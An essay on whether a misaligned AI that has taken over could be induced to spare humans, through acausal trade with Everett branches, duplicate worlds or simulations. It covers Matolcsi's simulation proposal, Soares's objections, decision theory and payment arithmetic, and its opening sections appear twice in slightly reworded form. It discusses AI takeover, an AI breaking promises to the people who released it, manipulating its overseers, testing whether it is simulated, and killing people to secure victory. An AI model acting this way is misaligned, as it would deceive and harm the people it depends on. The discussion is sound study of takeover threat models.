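# Spatially large universes and alien civilizations as substitutes for Everett branches in AI trade

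## How a misaligned AI could be paid to leave humans alive

Many people who study AI risk expect that an AI that seized control of the world and did not care about people would kill them. A smaller group of writers argue that it might spare them because a civilization elsewhere, much like ours but still in control of its own AI, would pay it to. In the best-known version of the argument, that civilization lives in another branch of the quantum world and pays by using a few of its planets for whatever the hostile AI wants.

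This version assumes that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true and that a fair share of branches keep control of their AI. Either assumption may be false, so people have looked for other trading partners on duplicate Earths in an infinite universe, in distant regions of an inflating space, among aliens, and even in merely possible worlds. All of these substitutes rely on the same bargain.

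### Misaligned AI and Everett branches

Here, a misaligned AI is one that is powerful enough to take over the world and has goals that are not what humans want. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no grudge against anyone, but it could use the Earth's matter to make paperclips, which would kill the people living there. Hardly anyone expects a real misaligned AI to care about paperclips, which stand in for any goal that nobody meant to give it.

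When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, it may pass through or bounce off, and an observer sees only one of these outcomes. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in the 1950s, both outcomes happen, and the observer splits along with the photon. Each resulting history is called an Everett branch. A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, and it acts as a probability. If the amplitude is 0.6 for passing through and 0.8 for bouncing off, the branch weights are 0.36 and 0.64. After the split, nothing can pass between the branches, and physicists disagree about whether the other branches exist.

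### Trading with someone you can never meet

Branches cannot communicate, so a payment between them has to be an acausal trade, in which each party acts on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose Ann and Ben live on islands with no boats and no radio. Ann wants there to be more oaks, no matter where they grow, and Ben wants the same for olives, but Ann's soil suits olives and Ben's suits oaks. Each has a very good description of how the other thinks. If Ann can tell that Ben will plant oaks only if he expects her to plant olives, and Ben can tell the same about her, then both do better by planting the tree the other wants.

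Whether a rational agent should act this way is a question for decision theory, and Newcomb's problem is the usual test. A predictor offers two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Someone who considers only what their choice causes takes both, since the money is already in place. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (2022) sides with the people who take one box, and notes that the predictor need not be very accurate. If its accuracy is q, taking one box yields q million dollars on average and taking both yields (1 − q) million plus $1,000, so taking one box is better when q exceeds 50.05%. This requires the predictor's act to depend at least a little on what you will do, and without that dependence it is better to take both.

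Under updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 for certain. An updateless agent pays anyway, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Many people find this perverse, and Dai has since said that he no longer fully endorses the theory, though he knows of no specific rival that he likes better.

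Civilizations that build AI are in a position similar to that agent's. Before the outcome is known, both the humans and the AI have reason to favour a policy where the winners give a little to the losers, though once it is known, following the policy leaves each winner with less.

### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi described the bargain in detail on the forum LessWrong in 2024. He starts from a future in which humans build an AI that shares their goals and then spread across a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to do the following.

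They run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and has not yet built anything much cleverer than itself. (If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, Matolcsi would use real planets with a fake sky.) In some of these simulations a misaligned AI takes over, and the humans outside watch what it does.

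The humans running the simulation hope that the AI will stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise do people no harm. They then want it to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm people, and so that they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. If it does all this, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, provided that it tortures no one. If it starts killing people, or delays the decision in order to test its surroundings, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

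A misaligned AI that has really won cannot rule out that it is in a simulation, and if successful humans run enough simulations, it probably is. Sparing people means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining ten if it is simulated. Once it has rewritten its own code to protect the people on Earth, it can still conquer everything else. The code will continue to protect them even as the AI becomes more confident over the years that its world is real.

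Matolcsi regards the simulation proposal as the same bargain as acausal trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. In both, humans in the winning worlds give up planets to save people in the losing ones, and nobody tricks the AI. He prefers to talk about simulations because he finds acausal reasoning easy to get wrong, and because a newly victorious AI might take the thought "I may be simulated" more seriously than trade with strangers. Soares and others who replied thought the simulations were unnecessary. They make no difference to an AI that simply counts planets. It would value a million simulations that pay ten planets each as much as one accurate prediction followed by a payment of ten million. But simulations offer a way to persuade AIs that reason less systematically. Whether a young AI could tell a simulation from reality is a hard practical question that arises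 only when the trade uses simulations.

One reply in the same discussion was that an AI that has won could also run simulations, far more than the humans do, in which it rewards its younger self for seizing everything. This would sway an AI that goes by the number of its copies, but it would do much less to sway one that counts planets. Rewarding itself from its own holdings gains the AI nothing, while the humans' ten planets come from a universe it does not own.

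The idea predates 2024. In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Turchin retells a promise that Rolf Nelson made in 2007. If humanity ever got a friendly AI, Nelson would ask it to simulate the rogue AI that might otherwise have existed, and to switch that AI off if it destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real rogue AI could then never be sure that it was not the simulated one. On his blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson judged the chance of success small but not negligible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom briefly discusses a related idea, "anthropic capture", in which an AI that suspects it lives in a simulation may start to behave as it thinks the simulators would like.

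Matolcsi would reward the AI for sparing humans rather than deter it from killing them, as Nelson would. This matters because a sophisticated agent may well refuse on principle to give in to threats, to avoid inviting more. Matolcsi therefore wants even an AI that kills everyone in its simulation to be no worse off than if it had never existed.

### Soares's case against large gifts

Soares argued in a 2022 post that a good decision theory would not lead a paperclip-maximizing AI to spare humanity. Some people had suggested that the AI would leave humans a few stars or galaxies, because agents with a good decision theory cooperate with one another. Soares thinks such agents cooperate when it gets them more of what they want, and a paperclipper created by careless humans gets more paperclips by turning the humans into paperclips.

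Soares considers whether humans could make a deal with the AI before releasing it. He assumes for the sake of argument that only they can release it and that it cannot manipulate them, though he believes it easily could. They examine its code, guess that there is a 50% chance it would later hand over half the universe, and release it for an expected quarter of the universe. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same. Since the AI's release did not depend on whether it would keep its promise, it breaks the promise and gets twice as many paperclips. For a real trade, the humans would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise, and specify what they want built in terms it could not twist. Soares says that people who could do both could more easily build an AI that shares their goals. A rival laboratory's AI might also offer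 the AI better terms than the humans can.

He also considers a promise based on simulations. If the AI gives humans half the universe, they will use it to run many simulated copies of the AI and reward the well-behaved ones with 1% of a universe. The AI would get 0.51 universes of paperclips by accepting and a whole universe by refusing, so it refuses. Friendly parties elsewhere in the multiverse face a similar tradeoff. To get humans half a universe here, they would have to fill half a universe with paperclips there, and they could do more good by using it for flourishing lives at home.

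This seems right to me as far as it goes, and Matolcsi does not dispute it. He proposes asking the AI for one planet rather than half of everything. The resources offered in return come from worlds where humans solved alignment, so the AI is not being offered what it already owns.

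## How a misaligned AI could be paid to leave humans alive

Many people who study AI risk expect that an AI which seized control of the world and did not care about people would kill them. A smaller group of writers argue that it might spare them because a civilization much like ours, which kept control of its own AI, would reward it for doing so. In the best-known version of this argument, that civilization lives in another branch of the quantum world and devotes a few planets there to whatever the hostile AI wants.

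This version assumes that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true and that a fair share of branches keep control of their AI. Either assumption may be false, so people have looked for trading partners who could make the same bargain on duplicate Earths in an infinite universe, in distant regions of an inflating space, among aliens, and even in worlds that are merely possible.

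### Misaligned AI and Everett branches

A misaligned AI here means one that is powerful enough to take over the world and whose goals are not what humans want. The standard example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It has no grudge against anyone, but it can make paperclips from the matter of the Earth, where people live. Paperclips stand in for any goal that nobody meant the AI to have.

A photon that hits a half-silvered mirror may pass through or bounce off, and an observer sees only one outcome. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in the 1950s, both happen, and the observer splits along with the photon. Each resulting history is an Everett branch. Each branch has an amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the branch weight, which works like a probability. If the amplitude is 0.6 for passing through and 0.8 for bouncing off, the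 two branches weigh 0.36 and 0.64. Nothing can pass between the branches after the split, and physicists still disagree about whether the other branches exist.

### Trading with someone you can never meet

Since branches cannot communicate, a payment between them has to be an acausal trade, in which each party acts on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose Ann and Ben live on separate islands and have no way to communicate or exchange goods. Ann wants more oaks in the world, Ben wants more olives, and neither cares where they grow. Ann's soil suits olives and Ben's suits oaks. Each has a very good description of how the other thinks. If Ann can tell that Ben will plant oaks only if he expects her to plant olives, and Ben can tell the same about her, then both do better by planting the tree the other wants.

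Whether a rational agent should act this way is a question for decision theory, and Newcomb's problem is the usual test. A predictor offers two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Someone who considers only what their choice causes will take both, since the money is already in place. Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, favors taking one box and notes that the predictor need not be very good. If its accuracy is q, one box is worth q million dollars on average and two boxes are worth (1 − q) million plus a thousand, so taking one box is better when q is above 50.05%. This argument requires the predictor's act to depend at least slightly on what you will do, and without that dependence it is better to take both.

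Under updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation. For example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays, even though this loses $100 for certain, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Many people find this perverse, and Dai has since said that he no longer fully endorses the theory, though he knows of no specific alternative that he likes better.

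Civilizations that build AI are in a position similar to that agent's. Before anyone knows the outcome, both the humans and the AI may favor a policy in which the winners give a little to the losers. Once the outcome is known, following the policy only leaves each winner with less.

### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi set out the bargain in detail on the forum LessWrong in 2024. He imagines a future in which humans build an AI that shares their goals and spread across a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and has not yet built anything much cleverer than itself. (If computers cannot do this, Matolcsi would use real planets under a false sky.) In some of the simulations a misaligned AI takes over,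 and the humans outside watch what it does next.

The humans running the simulation hope the AI will stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise do the people in its world no harm. It should then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. If it acts in time, the humans running the simulation reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, within limits such as a ban on torture. If it starts killing people, or delays the decision to test its surroundings, they stop it, and it can expect at most a server to run on.

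A misaligned AI that has really won cannot rule out that it is in a simulation, and it probably is in one if successful humans run enough of them. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. Once it has rewritten its own code to protect the people on Earth, it can still conquer everything else. It will grow surer over the years that its world is real, but its code will still protect those people.

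Matolcsi regards this as the same bargain as acausal trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. In both forms, the winners give up planets to save people in the losing worlds. He prefers to talk about simulations because he finds acausal reasoning easy to get wrong, and because a newly victorious AI might take the thought "I may be simulated" more seriously than trade with strangers. Soares and others who answered him thought the simulations were unnecessary. They are right about an AI that simply counts planets, which would value a million simulations that yield ten planets each as much as one accurate prediction followed by a transfer of ten million. The simulations matter only for AIs that reason less systematically, and only the simulation version of the proposal depends on a young AI being unable to tell a simulation from reality.

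One reply was that the AI could run simulations too. After winning, it could run far more of them than the humans do, and in them reward its younger self for seizing everything. That might work on an AI that is influenced by how many copies of it there are. It does little to sway one that cares about how many planets it gets, because it gains nothing by giving itself planets it already owns, while the humans' ten planets come from a universe it does not own.

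The idea dates back to at least 2007, when Rolf Nelson made a promise that Turchin (2021) retells in *Message to Any Future AI*. If humanity ever got a friendly AI, Nelson would have it recreate the rogue AI that might have existed instead, place the copy in a simulation, and switch the copy off if it destroyed humanity there. A real rogue AI could then never be sure whether it was the simulated copy. On his blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson judged the chance of success small but not negligible. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses a related idea called "anthropic capture", in which an AI that suspects it lives in a simulation may start to behave as it thinks the simulators would like.

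Nelson's proposal tries to deter the AI from killing humans, while Matolcsi's rewards it for sparing them. This matters because a sophisticated agent may refuse on principle to yield to threats, so as not to invite more of them. Matolcsi therefore wants even an AI that kills everyone in its simulation to end up no worse off than if it had never existed.

### Soares's case against large gifts

Soares was answering a more optimistic idea than Matolcsi's. Some people had suggested that a paperclip-maximizing AI would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies, because agents with a good decision theory are nice to one another. Soares thinks this misreads the theory, because such agents cooperate when cooperation gets them more of what they want. A paperclip maximizer that exists because humans were careless would get more paperclips by turning the humans into paperclips than by sparing them.

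Soares considers whether humans could make a deal with an AI before releasing it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that only they can release it and that it cannot manipulate them, though he believes that a real AI would easily get past them. In his example, the humans look at the AI's code, guess that there is a 50% chance it would later hand over half the universe, value this at a quarter of the universe on average, and release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. Keeping the promise did nothing to bring about the release, so the AI breaks it and gets twice as many paperclips. For a real trade, the humans would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise, and they would have to specify exactly what they want. Soares argues that people who could do both could probably just build an AI that shares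 their goals. And if a rival team's AI is close behind, the rival AI can offer the first AI better terms than the humans can.

He also considers simulations. Suppose the humans promise that, if the AI gives them half the universe, they will use some of it to run many copies of the AI and reward the well-behaved copies with 1% of a universe. The AI would get 0.51 universes of paperclips by accepting and a whole universe by refusing, so it refuses. Friendly parties elsewhere face a similar choice. To get half a universe for humans here, they would have to provide paperclips in exchange, and they could do more good by using the same resources where humans, or creatures like them, are already in charge.

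This argument against large gifts is hard to fault, and Matolcsi does not dispute it. He asks the AI to leave humans only one planet. The compensation would come from worlds where humans solved alignment in the ordinary way, so the AI would not be offered resources it already controls.

Soares is less definite about small gifts. A single star system is about one part in 2^75 (roughly 4 × 10^22) of what an Earth-born civilization could reach, and he agrees that this is easier to get than half of everything. He still expects nothing, because somebody has to pay for it, and any distant parties with goodwill have many things to spend resources on besides humans. One commenter under the post objected that he had not refuted the modest claim that a misaligned AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. Another asked why neighbouring Everett branches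 where humanity succeeded could not pay. The reply was that this looked "pretty dicey", because the parties would face transaction costs and the survivors would struggle to work out what the AIs elsewhere had wanted. By 2024, commenting on Matolcsi's proposal, Soares was willing to say that any benefit from the plan would come from payment by surviving branches, but he doubted there would be enough of them, since he expects failure to be much the same in all branches.

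### The payment condition

To work out how much payment is enough, let p be the success share, the fraction of the relevant worlds, by weight or frequency, in which a civilization keeps control of its AI. Each successful civilization, or payer, spends a fraction f of its resources on payment. In each failed world, sparing the humans reduces what the AI would otherwise have had by a fraction c. Suppose for now that all worlds have about the same resources and that the AI values a paperclip equally wherever it is.

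An AI that adopts the policy of sparing humans loses c in a share 1 − p of worlds and gains f in a share p of them. It comes out ahead when

p × f > (1 − p) × c.

If p = 0.1 and f is one millionth, the left side is one ten-millionth and the right side is 0.9 × c, so the AI gains as long as sparing humans takes less than about one part in nine million of its resources. If a payer gave only ten planets to save one, the condition would be 10p > 1 − p, and the bargain would fail if the success share p were below one in eleven. Matolcsi says the figure of ten is made up. Payers who learned that they had been lucky to succeed would have to run more simulations or pay more in each.

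Misaligned AIs will not all want paperclips. If one in a hundred wants paperclips and another one in a hundred wants gold obelisks, paying only in paperclips does nothing for people at the mercy of an obelisk-builder. Matolcsi argues that covering many possible goals does not multiply the price by the number of goals, and the algebra supports him. Suppose a fraction g of failed worlds contain the paperclipper, and payers spend the same fraction of their payment on paperclips. The paperclipper then gains p × f × g and loses (1 − p) × g × c. The g cancels, so whether the deal is worthwhile for the paperclipper does not depend on how common its goal is. The payers do need a fair idea of how often each goal comes up, or at least a way to draw one at random from the right distribution.

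Two of the failure cases in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) make a term on the left zero or close to it. Humans may have no real chance of ever ending up with a friendly AI, which makes p negligible, or nobody may run the simulation afterwards, which makes f zero however few resources the payment would have taken.

The inequality assumes an AI whose utility grows in proportion to its resources, which is the hardest kind to bargain with. An AI that cares mainly about its own survival, or about one large but finite task, gains almost nothing from the last star system and has much to fear from being in someone else's simulation. Soares also considers such an AI, but he grants only that a star is easier to get from it than a galaxy, and still guesses that humans would get nothing. Matolcsi at first hoped it would give humans far more than one planet, perhaps even a successor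 AI on their side, but he came to think this less likely after commenters pointed out that other simulators would also be making it offers.

### What sparing humans costs

Counting only the resources the AI would give up, c is tiny, since even the whole solar system would be one part in 2^75. Matolcsi thinks delay may matter more. An AI in a hurry might turn the entire surface of the Earth into factories for space probes, and keeping the planet habitable could slow the launch.

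An AI that delays its expansion into space loses resources because the universe is expanding. Each year some galaxies move too far away for anything sent from Earth ever to reach them. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of three galaxies a year, which is about one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. If other civilizations are expanding towards us, a late start also loses territory to them. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest of these is at least 100 million light-years away, since Earth would probably have been overrun already if they were more common, and he concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million. That figure is a ratio of distances, and with rivals on every side the loss by volume would be nearer three parts in 100 million, which the payers in the example could still cover.

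In his message, Turchin asks for more than Matolcsi does, suggesting that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on looking after people. For an AI with a whole galaxy, that would be the output of about 100,000 stars.

| What the AI gives up (c) | Smallest payment f if one world in ten succeeds | Smallest success share p if payers spend a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| One star system (1 in 4 × 10^22) | 1 in 4 × 10^21 | 1 in 4 × 10^16 |
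| One year's delay, cosmic expansion only (1 in 5 billion) | 1 in 550 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| One year's delay with rival aliens, Matolcsi's ceiling (1 in 100 million) | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 100 |
| A millionth of everything (Turchin) | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 2 |

A year may be too pessimistic. Matolcsi points out that a prudent AI would want time to think before launching probes it might lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars. But while the AI is still fighting for control, killing people may improve its odds, and he concedes that the bargain cannot compensate for this. If sparing a country lowered the AI's chance of victory by one percentage point, c would be about 0.01, some 90,000 times more than the payers in the example could cover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number killed, and would still pay two planets for a surviving remnant, or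 for people the AI had killed but preserved as working copies of their brains. He does not expect this to stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if they help it win. Another commenter pointed out that surviving humans might build a second AI, a risk that a careful victor will also consider.

### Who would want to pay

Suppose the reachable universe holds 10^22 usable planets and that success has a one-in-ten chance. Trading away a millionth of the planets means giving up 10^16 in each successful world, or 10^15 on average. In return, the trade saves the people of one planet in the nine out of ten worlds that fail. This is a very bad trade for a total utilitarian, who thinks twice as many planets full of happy people are twice as good. Matolcsi agrees, and says the part of him that holds this view rejects the trade.

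Most people value each additional planet less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the value of x planets is the natural logarithm of 1 + x. Going from no surviving humans to one inhabited planet then adds about 0.69, while giving up a millionth of 10^22 planets subtracts about one millionth. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain is 0.62 and the loss is one ten-millionth. Any other function that flattens out strongly leads to the same conclusion, as does the ordinary wish for one's friends and their children to live.

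People disagree sharply about how much more a larger future is worth. One commenter under Soares's post would gladly take a certain future of 100 million people, including loved ones, over a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of any future, however good. Another replied that strangers' lives still matter, however many there are and whether or not one ever meets them. The argument against paying went further in the exchange about neighbouring branches: one big universe may be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can do more together.

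A small number of people could pay for the bargain. If success left the universe divided equally among the eight billion people alive, a payment of one part in 100 million would equal the shares of 80 people, a figure Matolcsi uses himself. At a success rate of one in ten, the payment is nine times that, or the shares of about 720 people. He finds it hard to believe that a free society would have too few willing people, and he has said he would contribute his own share.

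But the AI has to predict what people will do after they are safe. Dai objected that nobody alive today can bind their future selves, any more than a child can commit the adult to spending a fortune on comic books. He added that money has diminishing returns for us partly because we run out of good ways to spend it, which may not happen to people who spend resources directly on what they ultimately value. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise if it cost only one part in 100 million of his wealth. He accepted another commenter's advice not to promise specific actions before people understand acausal trade better, since such trade may also expose them to blackmail. An uncertain payment can still be enough. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the winners will pay, f counts for half, and they can make up for this by planning to pay twice as much.

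## Two ways the argument from quantum branches can fail

The payment condition depends on the success share p, which could be zero or close to it for two reasons. First, many-worlds may be false. Then there is a single history, and if an AI has taken it over, no other branch contains humans who could pay. Second, many-worlds may be true, but nearly all the branches that resemble ours may end in AI takeover, leaving the surviving humans with too little weight to pay for everyone else.

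The AI gets nothing in return in either case. If there are no other branches, another place where people like us live might serve as a substitute. If all the branches end the same way, other places help only if things can turn out differently there.

### If there is only one history

Physicists describe the photon at the half-silvered mirror with a wavefunction, a mathematical expression that gives the chance of each outcome. Interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about what happens to the path on which nobody finds the photon. Suppose humanity's fate depended on one photon, and we lost because it bounced off the mirror. Whether anyone survived would then depend on which interpretation is right.

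In 2025 the journal Nature surveyed researchers on which interpretation of quantum mechanics they thought best. It emailed more than 15,000 researchers and invited people at a centenary conference to take part, and more than 1,100 answered. The shares in the table come from *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's article.

| Interpretation | Share choosing it | What became of the path where we won |
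|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | Measurement produced one outcome, and the other did not happen |
| Knowledge-based ("epistemic") | 17% | The wavefunction only described what an observer could expect, so there was nothing there |
| Many-worlds | 15% | It happened, in another branch |
| Pilot wave | 7% | The photon always had one path, and a wave guided it there |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | The wavefunction shrank to one outcome by itself |
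| Relational | 4% | Quantum states only describe relations between systems, so there is no second world |

The table's 15% for many-worlds is a share of survey responses and shouldn't be read as the probability that many-worlds is true. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers surveyed replied, and only 24% of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The others called it adequate, or a useful tool in some circumstances. Researchers with experience in the field disagree too. Only 20% of those who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics chose Copenhagen. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks the answers down by career stage and shows that every generation was divided.

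The pilot-wave view is less clear-cut than the table suggests. On that view, the wave still spreads along every path, though the particles follow only one. Some defenders of many-worlds argue that the empty parts of the wave have all the structure of a world with people in it, and so contain people. If they are right, there are survivors under pilot-wave theory too. Most supporters of pilot-wave theory, however, say that only the particles make up planets and people.

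Most interpretations predict the same experimental results, but spontaneous-collapse theories change the equation that governs the wavefunction, so experiments can test them. In these theories a lone particle almost never collapses, while a large object collapses almost at once because it has so many particles. The collapses should also warm matter very slightly and make charged particles give off faint radiation. Physicists looked for that radiation under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and reported in 2020 that they had ruled out the simplest theory in which gravity causes the collapse. Other collapse theories have adjustable constants, and experiments have only narrowed the range of values they can take. Detecting either effect would be strong evidence that there are no other branches, but failing to detect them would leave Copenhagen and the knowledge-based views as open as before.

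An AI that is unsure about many-worlds can discount the payment, just as it would if it doubted that the winners would keep their word. If it gives the theory a 15% chance, the survivors must offer nearly seven times as much. They could easily do so, because a single star system is a tiny part of what they own. But no payment is large enough for an AI that is certain there is only one history, and survivors who were certain of it would believe there was no lost branch to rescue.

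Matolcsi's simulation argument does not need other branches. If there is only one history, then either humans lost and the AI is real, or humans won and the AI is a simulation they are running. An AI that cannot tell which is true has a reason to spare people. When a commenter raised problems with trade between branches, Matolcsi answered that anyone who doubts the multiverse should forget acausal trade and consider the simulations instead. This helps only while the AI is uncertain whether it is simulated. Another commenter thought that an updateless AI would need neither simulations nor a multiverse, because it would take account of what might have happened, though its reward would then lie in a world that is merely possible.

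### A coin toss and a digit of pi

Even if many-worlds is true, someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of keeping control of AI cannot conclude that humanity keeps control in 20% of branches.

If you bet on the toss of a quantum coin, you have a 50% chance of winning, and after the toss half of the branches, by weight, contain a version of you who won. If you bet that the 10^100th digit of pi is even, you also give yourself a 50% chance, because nobody has calculated it. But the digit is the same in every branch, so either all versions of you win this bet or all of them lose. An agreement made beforehand that winners would share with losers would help you with the coin but not with the digit of pi, because if you lost that bet there would be no winner anywhere.

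Your doubt about the coin is quantum uncertainty, and your doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty. Doubts about AI mix both. Soares gives the example of someone who is evenly split on whether humanity can solve alignment because they don't know the relevant computer science. Whether a civilization can bumble its way to an AI that shares its goals is a fixed fact, like the digit of pi, even though nobody knows it yet.

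Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, so that humans succeed in 99% of branches, and an even chance that it is hard, so that they succeed in one branch in a trillion. You would then give humanity about a 50% chance. But an AI that has already taken over should be about 99% sure that alignment is hard, because takeovers are a hundred times as common if it is. If it is hard, the survivors hold a trillionth of the total weight. By the payment condition, they could still buy one star system, but they could not compensate the AI for a year's delay even by giving it everything they own.

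The AI might have reason to accept the bargain before it works out that humans were bound to fail. One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal pointed out that no AI starts out knowing this. It would have to gather evidence, for instance about how clever humans are, and the simulators could require it to commit first. Matolcsi's rule that the AI must rewrite its code early has much the same effect.

People disagree about whether an agent should honour a bargain about a mathematical fact once it knows the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Soares, took the problem in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100, and replaced the coin with the 20th digit of pi, which you could look up. He thinks the two cases are exactly alike and that an updateless agent should pay in both. A comment under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*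 quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it obvious that he should keep to policies that looked good from his own past point of view, but not obvious whether he should go back to a state in which he did not know basic arithmetic. An AI that does not go back that far will stop trading once it has done the mathematics.

These shares of branches are all measured by weight, so the survivors cannot increase their share by splitting into more branches. If they tossed quantum coins until their branch had split into a trillion, the pieces together would weigh the same as the original. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, defends ignoring the number of branches on practical grounds. Quantum events split the world all the time, so anyone who wanted as many successors as possible would have to keep track of every radioactive decay and could never finish adding up the effects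 of a choice. Wallace never published the paper and warns that he may no longer endorse it. Lev Vaidman also relies on weight in *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, where he considers a game that kills the player in most branches and rewards the player in the rest. He thinks the weight of the branches with dead successors is a good reason not to play.

### Seventy-five coincidences

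Soares used this distinction against the proposed trade in the comments under his 2022 post. He wrote that even if you think we have a 20% chance of making it, you need not think that 20% of the branches starting from here make it. He guessed that the result is "grossly overdetermined" by the present state of the world. By his rough calculation, if we are 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory, and the value the AI places on matter is proportional to the amount, the survivors could hardly buy one star for the losers even if they paid with everything they had.

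A coincidence with even odds happens in half of the branches by weight, so 75 independent ones all happen together in one part in 2^75. This success share p is practically equal to the cost c of giving up one star system, so the two sides of the payment condition are practically equal if the survivors hand over everything (f = 1). With 76 coincidences, the bargain fails. Each coincidence fewer than 75 halves the payment that the survivors need to make, so with 65 they could buy the star system for about a thousandth of their resources.

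Soares chose 75 because at that point a whole universe is no longer enough to buy a star. He did not offer it as an estimate of our distance from victory. If the AI must give up more than a star system to spare humans, the limit is much lower. The table uses the amounts from the payment calculation above.

| What sparing humans costs the AI | Coincidences the survivors can overcome by paying everything | By paying a millionth |
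|---|---|---|
| One star system | 75 | 55 |
| One year's delay, cosmic expansion only | 32 | 12 |
| One year's delay with rival aliens, Matolcsi's ceiling | 26 | 6 |

So if the AI is in a hurry, Soares's argument requires only about a dozen coincidences, rather than 75, to rule out a bargain with survivors who would offer only a millionth.

The calculation also depends on when the branches split, and Soares considers a range of times. Branches that split off at the "last minute" contain the same people who died here, but nearly all of them are dead there too. Some branches that split off much earlier will have done much better, but the people in them are strangers who could spend their resources on a vast number of other failed worlds besides ours. Matolcsi at first took "last minute" to mean the final 60 seconds and could not see why it mattered, but Soares had meant whatever date Matolcsi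 thought relevant.

### How quantum noise reaches everyday events

For earlier branches to differ, tiny quantum events have to grow into differences that people would notice. Billiard balls show how this can happen. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely a ball can have both a position and a sideways speed, so where it will strike the next ball is slightly uncertain. A slightly different point of impact sends it off at a slightly different angle, and the error grows as the ball rolls. If a ball rolls about 30 times its own radius between collisions, the error grows roughly sixtyfold each time, and eight collisions multiply it by more than 100 trillion. The physicists Albrecht and Phillips did this calculation in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012). Science News' *Rules for computing classical probabilities might depend on quantum randomness* reports that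 they found quantum uncertainty affects which balls collide next after eight collisions.

Molecules in a gas or liquid collide far more often than billiard balls, and Albrecht and Phillips conclude that the molecules' random motion is entirely quantum in origin. They trace the randomness of a coin toss to the same source. A machine that flipped a coin with exactly the same force each time would always get the same result, but flips by thumb vary, which they attribute to the jostling of molecules in the nervous system. On their view, every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. Albrecht, in *Origin of Probabilities*, traces the claim about molecules back to work from 1959. The extension to coins and everything else is more ambitious. In Nautilus, the philosopher David Papineau calls it very likely, and he gives the sex of a child as another example of "quantum chanciness".

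Molecular noise that can change a child's sex can also change who is born, because a slightly different moment of conception produces a different person. In branches that split from ours 50 years ago, many people under 50 are therefore different from those in our branch, including most of the researchers and executives who now build AI.

But noise in each small event does not have to show up in the result. Suppose a casino takes a million one-dollar bets, with a 1% edge on each, and a quantum coin settles every bet. Each gambler's results then differ from branch to branch, but the casino as a whole loses money in only about one branch in 10^23 by weight, a smaller share than one in 2^75. So a figure as tiny as Soares's is possible despite quantum noise. Whether it is plausible for AI depends on whether the fate of AI is more like the casino's total, in which a million chance events average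 out, or more like a billiard shot, in which one small difference grows.

### Could the outcome be that fixed?

Matolcsi thinks it is more like the billiard shot, and that it would be very surprising if survival took 75 coincidences over five years. For example, a war over Taiwan might halt chip production, and meanwhile the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for genetically enhanced babies and legalize the experiments. For the survivors' share to be as small as one in 2^75, every route of this kind would have to be extremely unlikely. He also sees no reason to start counting from the present. It would be enough for some human civilization roughly similar to ours to succeed, even one that split off 200 years ago, if its people were also unsure how alignment would go and came up with a similar proposal.

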